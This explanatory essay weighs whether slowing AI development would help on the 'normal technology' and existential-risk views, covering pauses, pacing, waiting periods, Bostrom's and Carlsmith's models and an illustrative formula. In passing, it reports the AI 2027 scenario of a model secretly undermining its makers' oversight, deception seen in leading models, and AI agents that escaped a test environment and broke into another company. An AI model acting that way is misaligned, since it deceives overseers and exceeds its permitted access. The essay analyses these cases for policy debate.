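# What an AI slowdown would achieve: can the "normal technology" view and the existential-risk view agree?

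## The two views and the kinds of slowdown

An AI slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed of AI development. A government might impose one by law, several companies might agree on one, or a single company might slow its own work. The idea moved to the centre of American politics in September 2026, when the heads of the biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development within a day of each other.

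Whether an AI slowdown would help depends partly on what one expects from AI, and two views have shaped much of that debate. The normal technology view holds that AI's effects will come gradually, as people put it to use, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. The existential-risk view holds that AI much more capable than people may arrive soon and could kill humanity or permanently disempower it. Two texts from April 2025 set out these views at length.

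### AI as normal technology

Princeton University computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* through the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, not trivial. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, and that they expect AI to have social effects nobody can predict.

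They divide a technology's development into three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Innovation turns methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by people and organisations, which can require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, gives an example of each stage: language models, a code editor with AI built in, and individuals who use AI to make simple apps of their own.

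Each step has its own speed limit, and the essay's evidence mostly concerns the later steps. Electric motors barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole plants around the production line, retrained workers and changed how they hired. More recently, AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, as better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but the process took over two decades because no one could let unsafe cars practise at scale on public roads.

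Where mistakes can do serious harm, the delay can be even longer. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child welfare. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods, chiefly regression. Newer methods can fail in ways that testing misses. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having already spotted the sepsis.

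The essay cites an August 2024 survey as evidence of ordinary use. In it, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The survey shows that many people can use a tool without using it for much of their work. It is now more than two years old, though, and doesn't establish how quickly later, more capable tools will spread.

The authors argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. They conclude that society has many chances to shape the outcome, and that the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant to the question of impacts." They extend this even to AI that improves itself. Many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, in time-consuming experiments, regulators and the habits of organisations, and a better technical design does not remove them. The guide adds that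 the limits *should* lie outside the system, so the thesis is partly advice about how to keep AI normal.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably rise indefinitely, but they dispute that greater capability necessarily leads to power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They think people can block that step with audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. They describe the opposing camp as pessimistic about blocking it and as relying instead on alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend. They would put the main defences downstream of the model, in cybersecurity, in screening of dangerous materials and more broadly in resilience, which is society's capacity to absorb, limit and recover from harms that nobody prevented.

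"AI as Normal Technology" relies on how organisations come to trust a technology in its case against catastrophic misalignment. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone gave it large ones. This argument works less well for a deceptive system than for a clumsy one, because a deceptive system would behave on the small tasks and misbehave later. The essay concedes that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, but it calls deception an engineering problem and points out that AI also helps to detect it. That reply assumes that detection keeps up, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether it will.

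The authors describe what they take to be the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it and leave out military AI. They assume that AI resembles earlier technologies closely enough for the theory of diffusion to apply, unless specific evidence shows otherwise. Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, making progress self-reinforcing.

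### The scenario in "AI 2027"

The existential-risk view starts from recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed fictional history of the near future. It predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, a research group in California, and his co-authors include the forecaster Eli Lifland and the blogger Scott Alexander.

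The scenario depends on automating a single occupation, AI research. On a Lawfare podcast, Lifland described an early milestone, the "superhuman coder", an AI system that programs as well as the best human but much faster and more cheaply. A company that owns one can do more research, which leads to an AI that can do a researcher's work, and that AI helps build a better one. *AI 2027* places these milestones within months of each other in 2027, ending with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. A jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years is usually called a fast takeoff.

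Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, lies somewhere along that road, but people use the term loosely. OpenAI uses it to mean AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A stricter term, strong AGI, means AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, at least as well, faster and more cheaply. A company could meet OpenAI's definition and still be well short of strong AGI.

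The danger in the scenario arises as AI systems take over more and more of the work at a fictional company named OpenBrain, under a shrinking number of human managers who matter less and less. A model named Agent-4, whose goals are not the ones its makers intended, quietly begins to undermine their oversight and prepares to shape its successor, Agent-5. None of this depends on hospitals or factories adopting AI, because the company that builds the AI also deploys it, and a laboratory can adopt its own tools far faster than a hospital can. Narayanan acknowledged in his keynote that software engineers and AI researchers had faced the question of how to adapt before lawyers or journalists did. He answers that the bottlenecks outside the laboratory would remain.

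Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview podcast, that the timeline in the *AI 2027* scenario matched Kokotajlo's median estimate when the writing began, but that this estimate had moved somewhat later by publication. The team still regarded 2027 as close to the most likely year for the takeoff. If someone spreads their probability over several decades, though, the most likely year may hold only a small share of it, and the median can fall years later. Lifland also granted that detail makes a story less likely to come true as told, but defended it as a way of producing specific hypotheses. So if the takeoff doesn't arrive in 2027, that would be much stronger evidence against the scenario's dates than against its mechanism.

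### Divisions within each camp

People who fear the same catastrophe want different things done about it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is against building superintelligence at all. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he wrote that every other plan he knows of either lets AI systems take charge or is at least as doomed as that. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, also takes the loss of control seriously, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes that companies can build AI safely if they slow down enough during the dangerous period. His own staff are split over the company's conduct. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it was racing irresponsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment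 science there, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, but said he thought the company was trying its best.

The normal technology side is no more uniform. In a note from September 2026, Narayanan argued that handing more research tasks to AI would not by itself bring an intelligence explosion, because people would still be a bottleneck between tasks. He made an exception for closed-loop AI research, which AI carries out from start to finish without people directing or checking it. This process, he wrote, could break the balance of human control, and regulators would do better to target it than to set thresholds of computing power. Narayanan, who co-developed the normal technology view, thus favours regulating a particular way of developing AI as well as its deployment.

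Others accept neither view. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) objected that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubted that people worried about safety should be arguing about an explosion at all. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, made a case for slowing down on behalf of people who want AI sooner, under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A person's opinion of the risk therefore doesn't reliably predict whether they want a slowdown, and it is even less reliable for predicting which kind they want.

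### Four things called a slowdown

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it. He lists it alongside progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risk. Restraint can take very different forms, and people in the 2026 debate used "slowdown" for four of them.

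A pause stops a defined kind of development for a time. Its supporters have to say what stops, for instance the training of models above a certain size, and they need an exit condition, the stated test that developers must meet before work resumes. They also have to reckon with catch-up: progress may run faster after the pause than before it, because chips and ideas accumulated in the meantime. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a pause by law, together with a ban on the most advanced AI. On a much smaller scale, OpenAI paused parts of its own frontier development after some of its AI agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. ("Frontier" in this debate means the most capable models of the day and the work of building their successors.)

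Pacing keeps development going but adjusts its speed to how well developers and governments are handling the risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) states that pacing does not mean halting model training. Companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. An observer can tell fairly easily whether a pause has stopped training, but pacing requires someone to judge repeatedly how much time is adequate while progress continues.

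A waiting period is a narrower rule that sets a minimum time between finishing a new model and using it to help build the next one. Customers can use the new model in the meantime, and older models can still assist the researchers. The rule acts only on the feedback loop that *AI 2027* describes. A wait of *w* days allows at most 365/*w* rounds a year in which each new model helps build its successor, so the limit is 26 rounds with a 14-day wait, six with 60 days and four with 90 days. A two-week wait changes little if a new generation takes half a year to build anyway, but if AI shortens that work to a few weeks, the length of the wait starts to determine how quickly new generations can follow one another.

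The remaining kind of slowdown limits release or deployment but not development. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aeroplanes, which must pass technical tests before they fly, and proposed blocking or reversing the release of models that fail. Regulators already do something similar in particular industries. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay describes how the self-driving car company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo, in large part because it lost its licence. On the normal technology view, deployment is the natural place to intervene because harm arises in use. But for anyone worried about Agent-4, these limits miss the main danger, because a model can do AI research inside a company that never releases it.

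Writers often treat these kinds of slowdown as the same thing. Smith, for example, explained "pace the frontier" as deliberately slowing or pausing AI progress. Amodei's own plan separates some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the speed limit on self-improvement and the pacing of the frontier as two separate principles.

In September, confusion between a pause and a slowdown made two men who partly agree appear to hold opposite positions. Days before Amodei's first essay, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a slowdown by saying "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Amodei then called for a slower pace, but he also rejects a pause, partly for the same reason. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, since beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead.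 The two may still disagree about how large the lead is and whether the United States should give up any of it for safety, neither of which Bessent addressed in that remark.

### The events of 2026

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them had signed by September. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", citing the speed at which AI had begun to help build AI and the break-in at Hugging Face. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that Elon Musk of SpaceX agreed within about an hour that Saturday, Sam Altman of OpenAI at half past twelve, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind at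 seven in the evening, though Hassabis said the details needed working through. Late that night the investor and former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules written to suit the companies they bind. On 30 November Amodei published Part 2, which outlined legislation. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter on Amodei's "Pacing 2.0", noted that Anthropic had also imposed a 14-day waiting period on itself, compared with the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law, and had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

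### Speed and the use of time

All of these proposals raise the questions of how fast AI will move and whether anyone would use the time a slowdown might gain. An answer to one is easy to mistake for an answer to the other. Tests of AI systems, the output of laboratories and adoption figures provide evidence on speed. The evidence on whether extra time would be used comes from what companies, legislatures and agencies have done with time they already had.

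Any combination of answers is possible. Amodei thinks that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, which left little to do with the extra months. He believes that researchers can learn more from today's models, and that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades, but they also write that the slow pace of regulation is a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now. On their view, whatever happens in the laboratories, there is plenty of work to do on institutional repair, which means building or mending the laws, agencies, expertise and defences needed to handle AI. Someone else might expect a fast takeoff and still think that a year's delay would be wasted. An extra year would matter a great deal if superintelligence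 were due in 2027, but that forecast is no reason to think that Congress would pass a law in that year.

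## What each view says a delay would buy

On the existential-risk view, a year's delay would be valuable mainly because researchers could use it to learn how to keep AI systems under control. On the normal technology view, society could use the year to repair its institutions, but some ways of slowing AI would leave society worse off than before.

### Time for safety work

Carlsmith argues that at each stage of AI development, developers need time to learn enough to be sure that the next systems they build won't kill or disempower humanity. In some realistic scenarios, an unrestrained race leaves too little time for this, and people survive only if developers slow down. He writes that accepting such scenarios as realistic while still opposing restraint amounts to saying "our plan is to die". He concludes that society should at least work on "building the brakes", meaning the ability to slow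 development if evidence shows that this is necessary.

Most of the argument depends on the claim that the scenarios are realistic, which Carlsmith assumes here and defends elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor don't accept that claim. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research can help to find out. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected gaps in the astronomers' measurements, which further observation resolved. They contrast this with a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade, which further observation can't resolve. The uncertainty about misalignment is a reason to reject drastic action now, but it also gives them a use for extra time, since they want governments to make reducing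 uncertainty a policy goal in its own right.

The premise about time also needs defending, because if AI systems can do the safety research, it isn't obvious why more time would help. Carlsmith wants to automate the research because he thinks human researchers are too scarce and slow for the job, but he argues that automated researchers need time too. Suppose AI made all research ten times faster, so that a stage of development that used to last a year lasted about five weeks. The automated part of the safety work would still get done, but people would have only five weeks to read the results, argue about them and decide whether to trust the AI that produced them. So the premise holds as long as some necessary part of the safety work can't speed up as much as AI development does. If safety research sped up more than everything else, the need for delay would shrink.

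How long a delay needs to be depends on what people plan to do with it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, would use the time to make people more intelligent so that they could solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. Copying human brains into software might be quicker, but he thinks the technology is far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Automated alignment research needs the least time of the three, but it rules out the simplest kind of pause, because somebody has to keep running fairly capable AI systems, with plenty of computing power, while everyone else holds back.

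The value of a delay also depends on when it comes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom models this in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that safety research makes moderate progress before AGI exists, because researchers can't yet study the system that matters. Once they can, he assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps a year, slower progress for several more years, and very little after that. He offers no measurements to support these assumptions. If they are roughly right, a month of delay just after AGI arrives is worth far more than a month today, which is close to Amodei's reason for thinking that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little.

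In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof objects to pauses on similar grounds, arguing that they don't maximise the time available at the most critical levels of capability. He proposes adjustable limits on the computing power companies may use for AI research, and a tax on deployment that depends on capability.

Waiting for the best moment is also risky. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper presented at a workshop on AI governance, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later wanted to. Under Carlsmith's distinction between building the brakes and using them, a government could start early on inspection, reporting and control over chips without yet deciding when to slow anything down.

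The AI Futures Project, which produced "AI 2027", has proposed a much longer delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo and five co-authors think people can't prevent superintelligence but could postpone it to 2040, so that the world is ready for it. They would slow the research, force laboratories to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. The last aim is surprising, because the normal technology side's main objection is that slowing AI down would concentrate power.

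### How drastic measures could backfire

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that interventions designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be normal technology. In that case, they think, the serious risks come from people who use AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare, undermining democracy or making money at others' expense. Society's most important defence against such people is resilience, which improves when many organisations have good AI and no single one is indispensable. Drastic interventions would weaken that defence by reducing the number of organisations that have good AI.

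The drastic measures they have in mind are chiefly nonproliferation policies, which limit who can obtain powerful AI through export controls, licences to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. They describe several ways these policies go wrong. When the whole economy relies on a few models, a flaw in one of them affects users everywhere, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. If somebody leaks a restricted model, a society that relied on the restriction has few other defences. Only the staff of a few companies can study the most capable systems closely. Attackers can ignore licensing rules or train their own tools, while hospitals and software firms that obey the rules lose the AI they would have used to find their own weaknesses. As training gets cheaper, governments also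 have to adopt harsher measures to get the same effect.

This argument is strong against licences and bans on open models, but weaker against a slowdown that doesn't restrict access. A 60-day waiting period at the leading laboratories would let defenders keep the models they already have, and it would give smaller developers a chance to narrow the gap. It would also postpone the next generation of defensive tools, which is a real loss if attackers get theirs from a developer who isn't waiting. Still, the claim that slowing AI would leave it in fewer hands needs a separate argument for each kind of slowdown.

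Carlsmith's most salient worry about restraint is concentration of power, and he thinks the risk is mostly international. A national regulator can tell companies to stop or go without controlling any AI itself, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Rival countries have no such neutral party between them. If the United States had to show its safety case to an international body, it would assume that Chinese staff would pass its secrets home, and the Chinese government would assume the same about American staff. Countries might then merge their projects into one, or the strongest might use its military lead to enforce restraint on the rest. Either outcome would concentrate a great deal of power. "AI as Normal Technology" also warns against concentration of power, and anyone who shares that fear therefore has more reason to oppose a global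 regime than a domestic speed limit.

The AI Futures Project wants both to avoid concentration and to slow everyone down, which is difficult because each additional developer has to be supervised. Narayanan and Kapoor call the tension "inescapable". They concede that spreading AI widely, such as through open models, could release a superintelligence if they are wrong about the technology. They advise policymakers to be ready to change course.

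They also object on principle that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Carlsmith finds it quite reasonable to hold a company that takes meaningful risks with every human life to a standard at least as strict as those for nuclear power and commercial flight. Both statements can be true, but they lead to different policies because the controversial belief here is about the size of the risk.

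Narayanan and Kapoor do not oppose regulation or preparation. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, reads their essay as an argument only against overly aggressive safety laws, such as the California bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not against laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or other present harms. The essay sorts resilience policies into four groups and recommends three of them whatever AI turns out to be. These three groups include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Such policies take time to put in place, and on the normal technology view the purpose of a delay would be to provide that time.

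### Faster progress afterwards

A delay is worth less if developers then catch up by using all the accumulated chips and methods at once. Bostrom warns that the resulting jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, and that society would miss the chance to get used to the weaker systems in between. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, at which point nobody can govern it.

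The size of the jump depends on how fast methods improve. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a year of research lets the same chips do the work of 2.8 times as many. Across the whole range, the factor runs from 1.8 to 5.3, not counting any new chips.

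If developers fully caught up after a pause, dangerous AI would arrive no later than it would have without one. Suppose they need two years to get from today's models to the first dangerous ones, but after a one-year pause they cover the same ground in one year. The dangerous models still arrive in two years. Safety researchers would have one more year with today's models and one less with the more advanced ones that come next. If Bostrom is right that safety research goes faster on more advanced systems, they would make less progress before the dangerous models arrived than they would have without the pause.

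But full catch-up requires chips and methods to advance during the pause as fast as they would have without it, which is unlikely if the pause is serious. Carlsmith expects research on methods to slow down when companies have less computing power for experiments and fewer people working on capabilities. Catch-up is then a side effect that reduces the benefit of a delay, and anyone who thinks it outweighs that benefit has to show that it does. How much catch-up matters also depends on how the slowdown is designed. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause that ends with everyone racing as before. He prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, so that developers never get to use all the accumulated chips and methods at once.

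### The benefits that people would have to wait for

Slowing AI down would also postpone any benefits it would bring. Some opponents of a pause emphasise economic growth. Simple growth models predict that if AI can replace human labour, it will raise growth rates tenfold or more. These opponents argue that AI would then drive nearly all improvement in living standards, so pausing it now would be like pausing electricity in 1880. Some of them also argue that human extinction would not destroy everything valuable, because a future that belonged to digital minds would still contain lives that matter.

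One reply is that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. Reed summarises an interview in which the guest calls this a "product overhang" and suggests society could spend years learning to use existing systems better, even if companies trained no new ones. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, make a related point about a slowdown nobody chose. With investors losing confidence and the research firm Gartner expecting the industry to spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 against $3.6 trillion in related revenue, they think slower construction will let developers concentrate on useful applications.

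The normal technology view strengthens this reply. If the benefits of AI depend on decades of adoption, delaying the next model by a year should delay the benefits by much less than a year. The lost benefits matter most to people who expect AI to transform medicine and the economy almost as soon as it is built. These are often the same people who fear a fast takeoff, so the group with the most to gain from a delay may also expect it to sacrifice the most benefits.

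Bostrom counts the people who would die during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and he believes superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares launching it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, their risk of death stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, going ahead raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, *x* would have to be below one third.

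That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. For most settings, he finds that the best delay is at most a few years. The best delay is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless. He advises moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. An earlier exercise, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, similarly found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

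Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Carlsmith thinks ignoring future people would be a glaring moral omission. He redoes the comparison with two background risks that a delay prolongs. An average person has roughly a 0.75% chance of dying in a given year (Bostrom's model implies 2.5%, which Carlsmith considers too high), and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. On these numbers, another year of delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and one percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

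Others object to measuring the outcome in life-years. In a LessWrong discussion, also titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, one commenter pointed out that ordinary people want their children to be happy, the world not to end and to live in a world they understand, none of which a count of life-years includes. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Yet Bostrom and Carlsmith disagree less about delay than their reputations in this debate suggest. Both favour slowing down once AI is advanced enough for the time to be useful, and both think it would be a mistake to demand near-certainty before going ahead. They differ over whether the delay should last closer to one year or to several, and over whether to hurry before it begins.

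### A worked example with invented numbers

A small model shows how these considerations combine. All the numbers in it are invented, and so is the unit, which stands for anything that puts good and harm on one scale. The net value of a delay of *T* months is:

**V = p·L·r·(1 − e^(−aT)) + (1 − p)·b·T − c·T**

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | credence in a fast takeoff, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain) | left open |
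| *L* | loss if there is a catastrophe | 1,000 |
| *r* | probability of catastrophe, given a fast takeoff and no delay | 0.2 |
| *a* | monthly rate at which safety work lowers that probability | 0.03 |
| *b* | monthly gain from institutional repair if AI is gradual | 0.5 |
| *c* | monthly cost of the delay, including forgone benefits | 1.5 |
| *T* | length of the delay in months | 12 |

If there is a fast takeoff, each month of safety work removes about 3% of the remaining risk. Twelve months of work lowers the risk from 20% to about 14%, which is worth 60.5 units when the potential loss is 1,000. If AI is gradual, a year of institutional repair is worth 6 units. In either case, the year of delay also loses 18 units. If *p* is the probability of a fast takeoff, the expected net benefit is 60.5*p* + 6(1 − *p*) − 18, or 54.5*p* − 12, so the delay is worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.22.

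At that threshold the delay is lowering the overall chance of catastrophe by about 1.3 percentage points a year, so these invented costs set a slightly higher bar than Carlsmith's range does. The results change a great deal with the other assumptions:

| Change from the invented values | A 12-month delay pays if |
|---|---|
| none | *p* is above 0.22 |
| safety work achieves nothing (*a* = 0) | never |
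| institutional repair is worth more than the delay costs (*b* = 2) | always |
| both of these (*a* = 0, *b* = 2) | *p* is below 0.25 |
| institutions get worse during the delay (*b* = −0.5) | *p* is above 0.36 |
| a catastrophe is ten times worse (*L* = 10,000) | *p* is above 0.02 |

So two people can disagree strongly about fast takeoff and still agree about a delay. With the original values, people whose *p* is 0.3 and 0.9 should both support a 12-month delay. They would disagree about its length, because the best delay is about 15 months for the first person and 44 months for the second. If *b* is 2, even someone certain that no takeoff is coming should support a 12-month delay.

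Two people who both put *p* at 0.6 will still disagree about a delay if one expects safety research to make progress and the other doesn't. If safety research achieves nothing while institutions make good use of the time, the usual positions are reversed, and the sceptic about fast takeoff should want the delay while the believer should not.

If nobody uses the time, *a* and *b* are both zero, so on both views the delay loses 1.5 units a month whatever *p* is. Evidence about speed therefore helps estimate *p*, and evidence about how the time would be used helps estimate *a* and *b*.

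Narayanan and Kapoor would object to putting any number on *p*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player has an exact model of the cards. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of past cases nor an exact model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. *L* is at least as troublesome, because counting every possible future life can make it large enough to outweigh everything else. These are good reasons not to take a policy straight from the formula, but it is still useful for finding out which assumption two people disagree about.

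The model can also express the test Narayanan and Kapoor would apply instead, which is whether a policy is robust, meaning that it still helps, or at least does no harm, if its main assumptions turn out to be wrong. The value of a delay changes linearly as *p* goes from 0 to 1, so a delay that is worthwhile at both ends is worthwhile everywhere between them, and nobody has to estimate *p*. At the gradual end, this requires *b* to be greater than *c*, so the gain to institutions from each month of delay must exceed the loss from that month. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to doubt that this demanding condition holds. In their guide, they warn that even relatively easy policies that both sides can support will be a huge challenge in practice.

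### What the example leaves out

The formula doesn't include catch-up, but catch-up would raise *r* if the jump after the pause is more dangerous than steady progress. With the invented values, a rise in the initial risk from 20% to just under 29% would cancel the benefit of a year of safety work.

The formula also assumes that one decision-maker controls all AI development. If half of the risk comes from rivals who don't slow down, the delay can reduce only the other half, and the threshold for *p* rises from 0.22 to about 0.50. The rivals may also catch up. Using the halving time of eight months, Carlsmith calculates that if the leader stood still, a developer with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. For this reason, he doubts that a pause could last for decades, but he thinks that a large coalition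 of countries could enforce limits on computing power for at least a few years.

Whether rivals would carry on depends partly on what they expect each other to do. In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If you expect the other country to rush, you have a reason to rush too, because it is safer if you win. If you expect it to hold back, you may well prefer to wait, because rushing would raise the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a government that assumes its rival will race may bring the race about. Carlsmith acknowledges that the example fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, because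 that government will rush whatever anyone else does.

The value of *b* could also be negative. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that a delay might come with licences that entrench a few companies. Bostrom adds that rules written in haste may produce paperwork that slows useful applications without addressing the real dangers, and that an exemption for national security may push AI work into the military, where the public sees less of it. Carlsmith notes that technical knowledge about safety rarely gets worse with time, but power can easily become more concentrated during a pause. It is also harder to tell when institutions are ready than when a technical problem is solved. In the formula, a negative *b* does harm only if AI is gradual. A dangerous concentration of power would do harm after a fast takeoff too, so the formula probably understates this risk.

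The two-way split between "fast" and "gradual" is also crude. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods might improve very quickly and still expect people to keep control, so part of their disagreement with the existential-risk view is about *r* rather than *p*. Their guide separates the two arguments, so a reader may accept what they say about slow economic change and reject what they say about safety. Such a reader could expect slow economic change and still think the danger is high, but the formula can't represent that combination. It also assumes that a delay leaves *p* unchanged, although a waiting period between generations of models is meant to make a fast takeoff less likely.

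Finally, nobody has to fix the length of a delay in advance. Bostrom extends his model to a decision-maker who doesn't know how dangerous a new system is and can test it while safety work goes on. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time researchers have cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy depends on the results, and usually means launching within a year or two if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom says the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to delay the launch when the system fails one.

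## Where the two sides have agreed when they met

The most productive direct conversation between the two sides began in July 2025, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, hosted a workshop. The participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

Sayash Kapoor, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini took part. Carlini drafted a joint statement from conversations at CSET and elsewhere. Kapoor, Larsen, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Lifland then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk magazine published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, on its blog in November 2025. The statement makes eleven points, five about how AI will develop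 and six mostly about policy.

This process favours agreement, because when six people edit a text until nobody objects, vague sentences are more likely to survive than exact ones. The footnotes and asides where one side explains its own position are therefore as informative as the eleven points.

### Normal until strong AGI

Both sides accept that AI is a normal technology until someone builds strong AGI. Before then, people who lose a task to AI can probably switch to another. Similarly, when AI takes over part of AI research, another part becomes the bottleneck, so research speeds up but not dramatically. Both sides also accept that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

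The statement about strong AGI follows almost entirely from the definition. A system that learns and adapts at least as well as the best people could also take up new tasks at least as well as they could, so workers could no longer escape automation by switching to them. One can accept this without believing that such a system is coming. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and in use within the decade.

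Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland concede more in the statement about the period before strong AGI. They accept that a laboratory can hand part of its research to AI without setting off a takeoff, so a rising share of automated work doesn't by itself confirm their scenario. They add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI, especially if it matches top people at many jobs long before it matches them at nearly all jobs.

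The phrase "developed and deployed" in the joint statement hides a deeper disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a laboratory could develop strong AGI on its own, for example by training larger language models. They regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so developing it would require a long feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. In "AI 2027", by contrast, Agent-4 becomes dangerous without leaving OpenBrain. The joint statement doesn't settle whether a system counts as deployed if a company uses it only for its own research, the case that most worries the existential-risk side.

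### The policies both sides support

The policy points also come with reservations, some of them in footnotes.

| What both sides support | Where they differ |
|---|---|
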